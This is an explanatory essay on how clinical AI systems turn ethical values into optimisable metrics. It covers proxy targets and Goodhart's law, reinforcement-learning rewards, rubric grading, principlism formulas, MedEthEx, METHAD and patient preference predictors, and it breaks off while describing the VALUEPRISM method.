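# Turning ethical values into metrics for clinical AI, and the risks of optimising proxies

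## What clinical AI is optimised for

Clinical artificial intelligence is software that learns from medical data and assists in patient care. Some systems estimate who will fall ill, some rank people for a scarce treatment, and others recommend drugs or answer medical questions. Developers build these systems by choosing a number and adjusting the software to make it as high or as low as they can. The number might be accuracy at predicting death, years of life gained, or a score on a checklist that doctors wrote. It is only a proxy for what patients and clinicians care about, such as health or a say in one's own treatment.

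A measure can improve while the patient gets worse, even when no software is involved. *Intensive Glucose Control in Older Patients With Diabetes* (Lazris, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching case of an active 82-year-old woman with diabetes. Her doctor followed her A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It stayed between about 8% and 9% with diet, exercise and later a low dose of metformin. Her son was worried and took her to an endocrinologist, who wanted an A1C of 6% and achieved it with night-time insulin, a second drug and the maximum dose of metformin. Her gait became unsteady, and she grew dizzy, tired and at times confused. Referrals to three more specialists led to more drugs. Her son was happy with the new A1C, but she asked her own doctor why she felt so terrible.

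The endocrinologist hoped to prevent a stroke, kidney disease or death, but Lazris and colleagues find little evidence that such low levels do so. One large randomised trial, ACCORD, ended early because more patients died under intensive treatment. Two other large trials did not find the extra deaths, but the only clinical benefit they found was fewer nonfatal heart attacks. Intensive treatment also multiplies the risk of severe low blood sugar by 1.5 to 3, and low blood sugar would fit the woman's symptoms. Her situation may be common. In primary-care records from Catalonia, *Potential Risk of Overtreatment in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* found an A1C below 7% in 26.6% of patients aged 75 or older who took insulin or other drugs with a high risk of low blood sugar. That figure is based only on an A1C cut-off, so it doesn't show how many of those patients felt unwell.

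Three terms apply both to this case and to software. The *intended value* is what the people responsible want more of, here the woman's health. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in its place, here her A1C. An *objective function* is the formula that training or allocation tries to maximise or minimise. According to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, designers have to code an abstract goal as a formula that produces a single number, and the system then takes whichever options make that number largest. It gives no weight to anything the designers leave out of the formula. The endocrinologist's formula, in effect, included only A1C, so it gave no weight to dizziness.

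### Four kinds of system

A *risk model* estimates the chance that something will happen to a patient. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records, for instance to flag patients likely to return soon after discharge. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, give the purpose as forecasting health outcomes from facts known at the start, to help with medical decisions. The developer first picks a *target*, or label: the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, with Y = 1 if it happened and Y = 0 if it did not. The usual method for such yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* sets out. It multiplies each of the patient's characteristics x by a coefficient β, adds up the results and converts the sum η into a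 probability π:

η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the outcomes in the records most probable. This is the same as minimising a *loss*, the sum of a penalty of −log π for each patient who had the event and −log(1 − π) for each who did not, where π is the predicted probability of the event. If a patient returns to hospital, the penalty is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% chance of return and 2.30 if it predicted 10%. The loss measures only how well the model predicts its target. If a hospital wants to find patients in need but trains its model on their costs, the model will learn to predict costs, even where they differ from need.

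An *allocation score* ranks people competing for something scarce. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, scores patients waiting for a liver by expected benefit. Its Transplant Benefit Score is M2 − M1, where M2 is the patient's expected survival over five years with the liver on offer and M1 is their expected survival over five years on the waiting list. The score combines 21 facts about the recipient with 7 about the donor, and NHSBT offers the liver to the patient in the country who stands to gain most. Under the earlier arrangement, the local transplant centre was offered the liver first and looked for its sickest suitable patient. American allocation also prioritises the patients who will probably die soonest without a transplant, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* explains.

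The choice of formula can decide who receives the liver. Suppose that, over the next five years, one patient would live for 0.5 years without a transplant and 4 years with one, while a sicker patient would live for 0.2 years without a transplant and 2.5 years with one. If patients are ranked by expected benefit, the first receives the liver because they would gain 3.5 years rather than 2.3, but if they are ranked by urgency, the second receives it because they would die sooner without it.

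Many treatments involve a sequence of decisions. Developers use reinforcement learning for these, training software to learn a *treatment policy*, a rule that takes the patient's current state and returns an action. Training raises the total *reward*, a score that the system receives for its actions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) derived a policy from the records of 3,608 patients with septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. All were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard drug for raising blood pressure, and the policy determined each hour whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose, each multiplied by a coefficient the researchers had fixed beforehand. They discounted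 later rewards by 1% an hour, so a reward five days away counted for about 30% of an immediate one.

In records from other hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). Because this comparison uses deaths, it is better evidence than a high total reward would be. It is still observational, since nobody assigned patients to follow the policy. Doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the records do not contain.

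Other developers keep the reward simple. A common scheme, which *medR* (2026) uses as a baseline, gives +100 if the patient survives to discharge, −100 if the patient dies and nothing in between. This signal comes only once per stay, so designers are tempted to add more frequent ones. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a reward based on length of stay can favour sending patients home too early, and that the weights in any combined reward contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Zhao wants researchers to vary the reward as a main part of their analysis. If small changes to it produce very different policies, they have found a problem with the reward's specification and have no grounds for choosing among the policies.

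A *medical language model* answers questions in ordinary prose, and there is usually no recorded outcome to check the answer against, so developers rely on people's judgements. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Raters rank several answers to the same question, a second model (the reward model) learns from the rankings to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used a team of only about 40 contractors.

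Developers can also score answers with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria that an answer should meet or avoid. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a value between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. A *grader model*, itself a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, an answer might meet criteria worth 8 and 5 points, miss one worth 7 and make an error worth −6. It would score (8 + 5 − 6) / 20, or 0.35. Companies also use such scores to promote products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians together with a new test, HealthBench Professional, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on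 clinical tasks* reports the company's result that its model beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access.

Developers first used rubrics to test models and now also train on them. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones. Its reward is +1 for each desirable criterion that an answer meets and −1 for each undesirable one, averaged over the criteria relevant to the question, so an invented laboratory result has the same weight as a well-organised note. For the final evaluation, Yang and colleagues used rubrics that people had written for each conversation, because marking a model on the criteria used to train it would have been circular.

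### Observing a measure and optimising it

A clinic can use A1C to monitor how its patients are doing or as a target to lower, but treating it as a target changes what it can show about the patients. The 82-year-old's A1C of 8% reflected her diabetes while she managed on diet and exercise, but once insulin and two other drugs had lowered it to 6%, it mostly reflected the drugs. The same can happen across a whole health system. *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* reports that an A1C below 7% remains a common quality measure for patients under 65. The study looked for overtreatment partly because a campaign against undertreatment may cause it.

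In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording, which *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means a goal, not the recorded outcome that a risk model learns.) *Building less-flawed metrics* traces a related observation to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw people exploit the metrics applied to them. Goodhart had instead noticed that relationships in economic data fail when the rules change, which can happen without anyone cheating. Strathern's "ceases" is too strong for medicine. Lowering an A1C that is well above 9% probably still helps most older patients, and the harm seems to begin at lower levels.

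Medical researchers ran into this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that a trial uses in place of outcomes such as death or stroke. Surrogates save time, because a laboratory value or a heart tracing may change within days, while deaths take years to accumulate. The best-known warning about them comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives as well, and CAST tested whether they did.

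*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's summary, describes how investigators recruited patients with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90% entered the main stage, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage.

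The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients (7.7%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and 22 among 725 (3.0%) on placebo. Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial after an average follow-up of ten months. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died. A continuation with the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of excess deaths.

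CAST is persuasive because its first stage confirmed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered the comparison. A failure on the proxy therefore cannot explain the deaths, and nobody had gamed the measure. A treatment policy rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs and would have scored very highly. The trial does not discredit every surrogate, or even these drugs for every patient. The 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the finding from survivors of heart attacks to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

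### Value choices in a kidney equation

A proxy involves choices about values even before anyone optimises it. Yu and colleagues show this with the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a short regression equation that estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Measuring filtration directly is more accurate but laborious. Doctors use the estimate to diagnose and stage kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who may receive or donate a kidney.

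The equation's developers first had to choose whose data to use. Most of the original study groups consisted of Black and White participants, and nobody knew how well the equation would work for others. The developers then made agreement with measured filtration their main goal, and had to decide how to assess that agreement and how much error to accept. Until 2021, guidelines recommended an adjustment for race (Black or non-Black) because it brought the estimates closer to the measurements. In 2020, major hospitals began to object that the adjustment could delay access to transplants and treated race as biological.

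Because of the cut-offs, a modest adjustment can matter a great deal. Suppose patients qualify for a transplant list at an eGFR of 20 or below, and the adjustment raises a Black patient's estimate by 16%. An estimate of 18 becomes 20.9, and the patient has to wait. Removing the adjustment has drawbacks too, since a lower estimate can disqualify someone from donating a kidney or rule out a useful drug. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation, fitted without race, to balance performance and equity. Yu and colleagues consider choosing accuracy as the criterion, or looking at only some of the outcomes, to be a value judgement in itself.

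Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for such judgements. *Principlism* is an approach built on autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, with no fixed ranking among them. Solanki, Grundy and Hussain (2022), in *Operationalising ethics in artificial intelligence for healthcare*, explain each principle with problems from clinical software:

- Autonomy is self-determination, which includes informed consent. Patients may struggle to give it when an algorithm is too opaque for anyone to explain.
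- Beneficence means contributing to people's wellbeing. Someone with severe depression may need fuller treatment than an app can provide.
- Nonmaleficence means keeping foreseeable harm to a minimum. A health chatbot that stops working can hurt a person who depends on it.
- Justice covers fair representation and protection from discrimination. Developers have trained melanoma detectors largely on images of white skin, and the detectors are inaccurate on darker skin.

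More than one principle usually applies to the same patient. The endocrinologist who lowered the 82-year-old's A1C to 6% was trying to prevent a stroke, which comes under beneficence. What may have been episodes of low blood sugar come under nonmaleficence, and her own view of the trade-off comes under autonomy. Principlism requires her doctors to consider all of this, but it doesn't specify how much unsteadiness when she walks is worth accepting for a lower risk of stroke.

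## Whether an ethical framework can be expressed as a quantity

Principlism lets doctors weigh its four principles case by case, but developers who want software to apply them must decide in advance how to weigh them. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented 67-year-old patient whose pancreatic cancer has spread and for whom two lines of treatment have failed. The patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis, but a third line would add very little time and be considerably toxic. An AI agent that recommends palliative care goes against the patient's wish, while one that gives the treatment may hasten death. The agent's choice depends on the ethical theory behind its objective function.

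### The form of each framework

*Consequentialism* judges an act by its results, so it is the easiest theory to write as a formula. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, a program that follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure p on a scale from −2 to +2 and its likelihood q as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY recommends the action a with the highest total:

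U(a) = Σ p × q, summed over everyone affected

Suppose third-line treatment would very likely make the cancer patient miserable (−2 × 0.8) and might comfort a daughter a little (+1 × 0.5). Its total is −1.1. Palliative care would very likely bring the patient some comfort (+1 × 0.8) and might distress the daughter (−1 × 0.5), for a total of 0.3, so JEREMY recommends it. The patient's wish matters only to the extent that ignoring it causes displeasure. Anderson and colleagues gave up on this theory because most ethicists think it allows people to violate one person's rights whenever others gain enough.

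In *deontological* theories, whether an act is right depends on duties and rights, which work best as constraints. The software first removes every action that breaks a duty, then maximises U(a) over the rest. A rule against treating competent adults who refuse removes forced treatment from the options, however high its score. The rule doesn't settle the cancer patient's case, because a right to refuse treatment is not a right to receive any treatment one asks for, so both options remain and the formula still has to choose between them. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, adds that deontological models assume someone can define the duties fully in advance, an assumption that fails where a situation calls for judgement.

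Principlism falls between the two. Anderson and colleagues trace its structure to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties and that each is binding unless a stronger one overrides it. The natural formula is a weighted sum of scores for autonomy (A), beneficence (B), nonmaleficence (N) and justice (J):

V(a) = w_A·A(a) + w_B·B(a) + w_N·N(a) + w_J·J(a)

Suppose the third-line treatment scores +1 for autonomy and −1 for nonmaleficence, palliative care scores the reverse, and the other two principles are ignored. Treatment then scores higher overall if the weight on autonomy (w_A) is larger than the weight on nonmaleficence (w_N), and palliative care scores higher if it is smaller. A developer who fixes these weights has gone beyond principlism. Ross advised using intuition when duties conflict, but Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify whatever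 they felt like doing.

*Virtue ethics* is about the character and practical wisdom of the person who acts, and *care ethics* is about the relationship between the person giving care and the person receiving it. Kimani uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, which has four phases: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. In Kimani's example, a robot detects distress in an agitated patient with dementia and calms the patient with soothing sounds and movements. An objective function that measured agitation would give the robot the same score as a nurse who had sat with the patient and worked out what was wrong. Designers could add a term for minutes of human contact, but a nurse could spend those minutes without paying attention to the patient. A consequentialist may reply that nothing is missing if the patient is equally well in every respect. Kimani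 thinks something is still missing, and a better measure of agitation could not settle the disagreement.

### Arguments for and against using numbers

Putting weights on values makes them easier to challenge. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) point out in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing which features of a case produced them, or how strongly. If a program displays the weight it gives to autonomy, an ethics committee that disagrees can name the weight it would change and explain why. Numbers may also make decisions more consistent. This has some value because, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) stress in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, human moral judgement suffers from ignorance, confusion and bias.

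Vague principles also cause problems, because a company can claim to follow them without changing anything. *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare* (Bürger, Amann and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 75% of major ethics guidelines for AI offered only high-level principles with very little detail. Bürger and colleagues therefore want operational definitions, which specify the observations or procedures that would show whether a system meets the standard.

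Explicit weights help only if someone examines them. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the bioethicist Ricky Mouser argues that AI researchers mostly copy their metrics from popular earlier papers. A metric may catch on because it is easy to calculate, and by the time ethicists or regulators get involved, researchers have already settled the moral trade-offs by adopting it. People then see the number improving and assume they agree about the value. Mouser is describing research habits, so his argument is stronger against choosing metrics carelessly than against measurement itself.

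The deeper objection is *incommensurability*, the idea that some values share no common scale. Philosophers test for it by slightly improving one of two options that a person cannot rank. Suppose a patient cannot rank six months of life on chemotherapy against three months at home without it. If the two options were equal in value, an extra day of life on chemotherapy would make that option better. Many people would still be unable to rank them, so the options were not equal, even though neither was better. A single number for each option cannot represent this, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

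The best reply is that the patient still has to choose, and software can work with a range of weights. The software can recommend an option that scores highest under every weight in the range, and report a conflict if no option does. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest something similar for hard cases, in which the program would show which weights lead to stopping treatment and which lead to continuing it. This keeps the benefit of explicit numbers but gives no single best answer in the cases where people most want one.

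A more practical problem is that the value of an outcome depends on the patient's circumstances. An extra month of life may mean little to one patient and a great deal to another, so no fixed number of points for a month will suit both. Developers can add these circumstances as inputs, but each addition makes the program harder to use, and developers cannot know in advance everything that will matter.

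### Justifying a metric for a value

Social scientists use the term *construct* for something they can't measure directly, such as intelligence, wellbeing or autonomy. A measure has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. Researchers check whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether unrelated factors affect it, and whether it predicts what the construct should predict. A measure can be reliable, in that different raters give the same score, without being valid. For example, outsiders often rate the quality of life of people with disabilities lower than those people do themselves. If doctors fill in a quality-of-life questionnaire on behalf of these patients, they may all agree on the score and still be measuring their own assumptions.

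For an ethical value, people must first agree on what the construct is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, separate a *concept*, such as fairness, from its *conceptions*, which are specific interpretations of it. They justify a metric in two stages:

1. **From concept to conception.** Ask what the concept ought to do for people in this setting, and choose the interpretation that does it best.
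2. **From conception to metric.** Break the conception into measurable parts, justify including each part, and then justify the weights.

Their insurance example shows why the first stage matters. If fairness means that everyone shares all risks, insurers should charge everyone the same affordable premium. If it means that people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, premiums should rise with risk. Someone who judged fairness by how equal the premiums were would be applying the first conception and might wrongly condemn an insurer that followed the second.

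The same procedure works for autonomy. If autonomy means getting what one asks for, a hospital could count how often treatment matches the patient's request. If it means making an informed and unpressured decision, that count would wrongly include patients who misunderstood what they agreed to. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a third conception, in which advice should respond to the patient's stated values. The study gave four families of language models clinical cases with an added statement of the patient's values, such as that quality of life matters more to them than length of life. The statements covered six dimensions, with two opposing statements for each, and a control included no stated preference. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its recommendation from 1 to 5 and reported whether the patient's values had influenced it. Both measures are useful because a model could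 report considering the patient's values while recommending what it would have recommended anyway.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that one value will often need several metrics, and that people will go on disagreeing about conceptions of that value. Given this disagreement, they want assessors to state which conception they adopted and why. Critics can then tell whether to object to the interpretation or the measurement, though stating the conception doesn't prove the metric right.

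### MedEthEx: learning a rule from cases

Anderson and colleagues tried to use ethicists' answers to learn how duties rank. Their program, MedEthEx, covers one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program scores both actions on three duties. For nonmaleficence and beneficence, the scale runs from −2, a serious violation, to +2. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous refusal must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. These scales allow 18 possible cases, and the program trained on four of them. Each number in the table is the correct action's score minus the other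 action's score.

| Refusal | Correct action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug to ease a viral illness, because of untrue rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
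| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, out of a resignation that the doctor attributes to depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each case produced four negative examples. The program then used *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds for the differences in score:

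- autonomy ≥ 3
- nonmaleficence ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Health workers should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or a large loss of benefit. Under this rule, they would accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in 7.

A weighted sum could not have produced this rule. Let a, n and b be positive weights for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. The religious refusal requires 3a > 4(n + b), because autonomy has to outweigh the other two duties. The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 4(n + b) > 4a, so 3a would have to be greater than 4a, which is impossible. Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules because they thought linear weights could not express how duties relate, and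 two of their training cases prove this for these scores. The first condition on the list works more like a constraint, since a fully autonomous refusal decides the case whatever the other scores are.

The evidence that MedEthEx gives good advice is thin. The correct answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule covers the remaining 14 cases, but they did not compare its results with the judgements of ethicists outside the project. People also have to make many of the moral judgements before the program starts. In the surgery case, someone has to decide that the patient's resignation comes from depression rather than a considered view. A doctor who dislikes a refusal may be tempted to call it less than fully autonomous, and under the rule the doctor should then try again.

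### METHAD: learning weights from ethics committees

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a Medical Ethics Advisor intended to handle many kinds of dilemma. The program takes 20 inputs per case and recommends for or against a treatment. The user enters how far the treatment might lengthen or shorten the patient's life, how it might change their quality of life, and how likely each effect is. A slider records whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one. Other inputs cover the patient's willingness to take risks and their capacity to decide, rated on four levels. If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well any advance directive fits the decision and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

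The model is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of named nodes with weighted connections. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case and others represent principles such as autonomy. At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and an S-shaped function S converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

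new value of node i = S(Σ w_ji × x_j)

Here x_j is the current value of node j and w_ji is the weight of its connection to node i. Suppose S is the logistic function, and full capacity and adulthood, each with the value 1, influence autonomy with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The autonomy node then has a value of S(1.2), or 0.77. Without capacity, it would be S(0.4), or 0.60. The calculation repeats until the values settle. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

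A *genetic algorithm* found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them and occasionally changes them at random. The answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a source gave no solution, the institute's ethics team supplied the decision it thought a clinical ethics committee would probably reach. Meier and colleagues also added variants of the cases with one value changed, so that the algorithm could learn which inputs mattered.

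METHAD's developers split the cases three times into two thirds for training and one third for testing, and trained ten models on each split. They counted outputs of 0.5 or more as approval. By that measure, METHAD's outputs matched the ethicists' judgements in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases, which is about six mismatches in each test set of 23. Agreement on test cases was highest for patients' refusals (92%) and much lower for futile treatment (60%). It was 27% in mental health, but there were only three such cases.

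METHAD's most informative failure was in cases where competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness declining a blood transfusion. It consistently rated treating these patients against their will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. Many training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had trouble learning that autonomy can override this. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding cases in which autonomy decides. A constraint like the first condition in MedEthEx would have ruled out the error, but the researchers had rejected purely logical rules because these allow only true and false, which suits few real discussions. A hybrid might do better, with a constraint for refusals by competent adults and weights for everything else.

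Ethicists responded with many commentaries. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object that many inputs are subjective, so two users could get different advice about the same patient. They also argue that the scale has no neutral midpoint and that METHAD favours intervention, partly because it counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms. The lack of a neutral midpoint matters little by itself, since an output near 0.5 signals a borderline case. METHAD's errors when competent patients refuse treatment are better evidence that it favours intervention.

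Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue that METHAD can at best reproduce the ethicists' verdicts, including their mistakes, because it has nothing else to learn from. Software that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests reveal which early scans they misread. Textbook cases with settled answers may also be a poor guide to difficult ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues propose training on very large samples of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that such data record which outcomes people say they prefer, which is only a proxy for what is right.

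METHAD also leaves out justice. Meier and colleagues explain that countries distribute medical resources according to different theories, with no consensus on which is correct. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, reply that developers cannot avoid the issue, because patients already have unequal access to the care that such a program would advise on. The omission may do little harm when a patient refuses a transfusion, but it would matter if a family asked for prolonged treatment in the last intensive-care bed.

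Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, call METHAD a "technically sweet solution to a non-problem". Meier and colleagues do suggest some uses, such as teaching students or giving informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee. The published results show that a small network can imitate ethicists fairly often, but not that it helps anyone make better decisions.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

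Autonomy is hardest to measure when patients can no longer express a choice. Most people never write an advance directive, and existing ones often don't cover the decision at hand, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who should follow the standard of *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would choose if able and a moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would choose.

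Surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would choose. A systematic review found that they erred in about a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they do no better than chance, but guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, which is more than the review found. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that the task is also very stressful for relatives. Often no option is medically best, so the choice depends on the patient's values.

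A *patient preference predictor* would estimate the choice statistically, from what similar people say they would want. Its personalised successor, the P4, is a language model trained further on the patient's digital traces, such as social media posts. Developers can measure the accuracy of either only on people who can still answer, and those people's preferences may later change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

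Even a predictor that is usually right may use no information about patients' reasons. If 70% of people of a certain age and background would refuse a ventilator, predicting "refuse" for all of them is 70% accurate, but wrong for everyone who would accept one. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* considers this reliance on demographics a threat to autonomy, because the patient's own values should guide the decision. A P4 uses more personal evidence, but *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that its output is still an inference from patterns, which differs in kind from a preference that someone has formed deliberately and authorised others to act on.

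Defenders of predictive software can reply that a wife who reports what her husband would have wanted is also making an inference. If her guess respects his former autonomy, a more accurate guess by software should respect it at least as much. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts surrogates but rejects all prediction, though it leaves open whether the wife's judgement is respectful because it is accurate. Her husband may have appointed her, and she can explain her answer in terms of what he cared about, whereas a demographic predictor may reach the same answer from his age and postcode.

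Suppose two unconscious patients both avoid a ventilator they would have refused, one because she left clear instructions and the other because his doctors correctly predicted his preference. A metric that counts matches between treatment and preference would score both cases the same, even though only the first patient made the decision. Following the prediction is still valuable because it spares the second patient unwanted treatment, but it is closer to beneficence than to autonomy. This would change if patients, while still competent, could read and correct a predictor's answers and authorise doctors to rely on it. The doctors would then be carrying out the patient's own decision about who or what should choose.

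## Deciding whose values to measure

A preference predictor is meant to follow one patient's values, but most treatment decisions also matter to doctors, relatives and whoever pays. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test. The normal cut-off is 10 in the United States and 7 in many other countries, so whether he counts as deficient depends partly on where he lives. His doctors know of no mutation or other cause. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects and probably little or no gain in adult height. The boy might want to try for even an extra 2 cm, while his doctor might think that gain isn't worth the injections.

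Yu and colleagues gave the case to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and told it to act as the treating doctor, the insurance company or the boy's parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes two of the answers. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, and gave scientific reasons for refusing it when acting as an insurance representative. The medical facts were the same both times. Better evidence about how much the boy would grow might narrow the disagreement, but his family and the insurer would still value 2 cm differently.

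GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models also respond to the values described in a case, though often not enough to change their advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the value-laden sentences in a set of clinical cases and gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The recommendation changed in 3% of trials when the researchers repeated the original case, in fewer than 9% when they changed only the wording, and in 23% when they reversed the meaning, for instance so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The study asked the models to act as doctors, so it doesn't show how a newer model would act on an insurer's instructions.

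### Inferring priorities from choices

A hospital choosing a model would want to know which values it favours by default. Asking the model is unreliable, because language models and doctors both make choices that conflict with the values they state. Chandak and colleagues therefore built VALUEPRISM, which infers priorities from decisions in 50 clinical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain and needs a ventilator. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment. The two legal options are to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care.

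GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Doctors reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. They often rejected a draft because the decision depended on medical evidence rather than on values, or because the dilemma seemed contrived. The method then has four steps:

1. **Tag the options.** For each of the four principles, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral.
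2. **Subtract.** The second option's tags, subtracted from the first's, give a difference Δ between −2 and +2 for each principle. The differences must include both positive and negative numbers, so that every choice involves a trade-off.
3. **Fit the weights.** Let p be the proportion of answers that favour the first option. Logistic regression finds the weights w that best explain the choices across all 50 cases: log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J
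4. **Convert the weights to shares.** The share for each principle v is e^(w_v / 0.262), divided by the sum of the same expression for all four principles. The shares add up to 100% and form the *value profile*.

The constant 0.262 comes from a simulation. Chandak and colleagues created 500 artificial decision-makers with known priorities, and this constant came closest to recovering those priorities.

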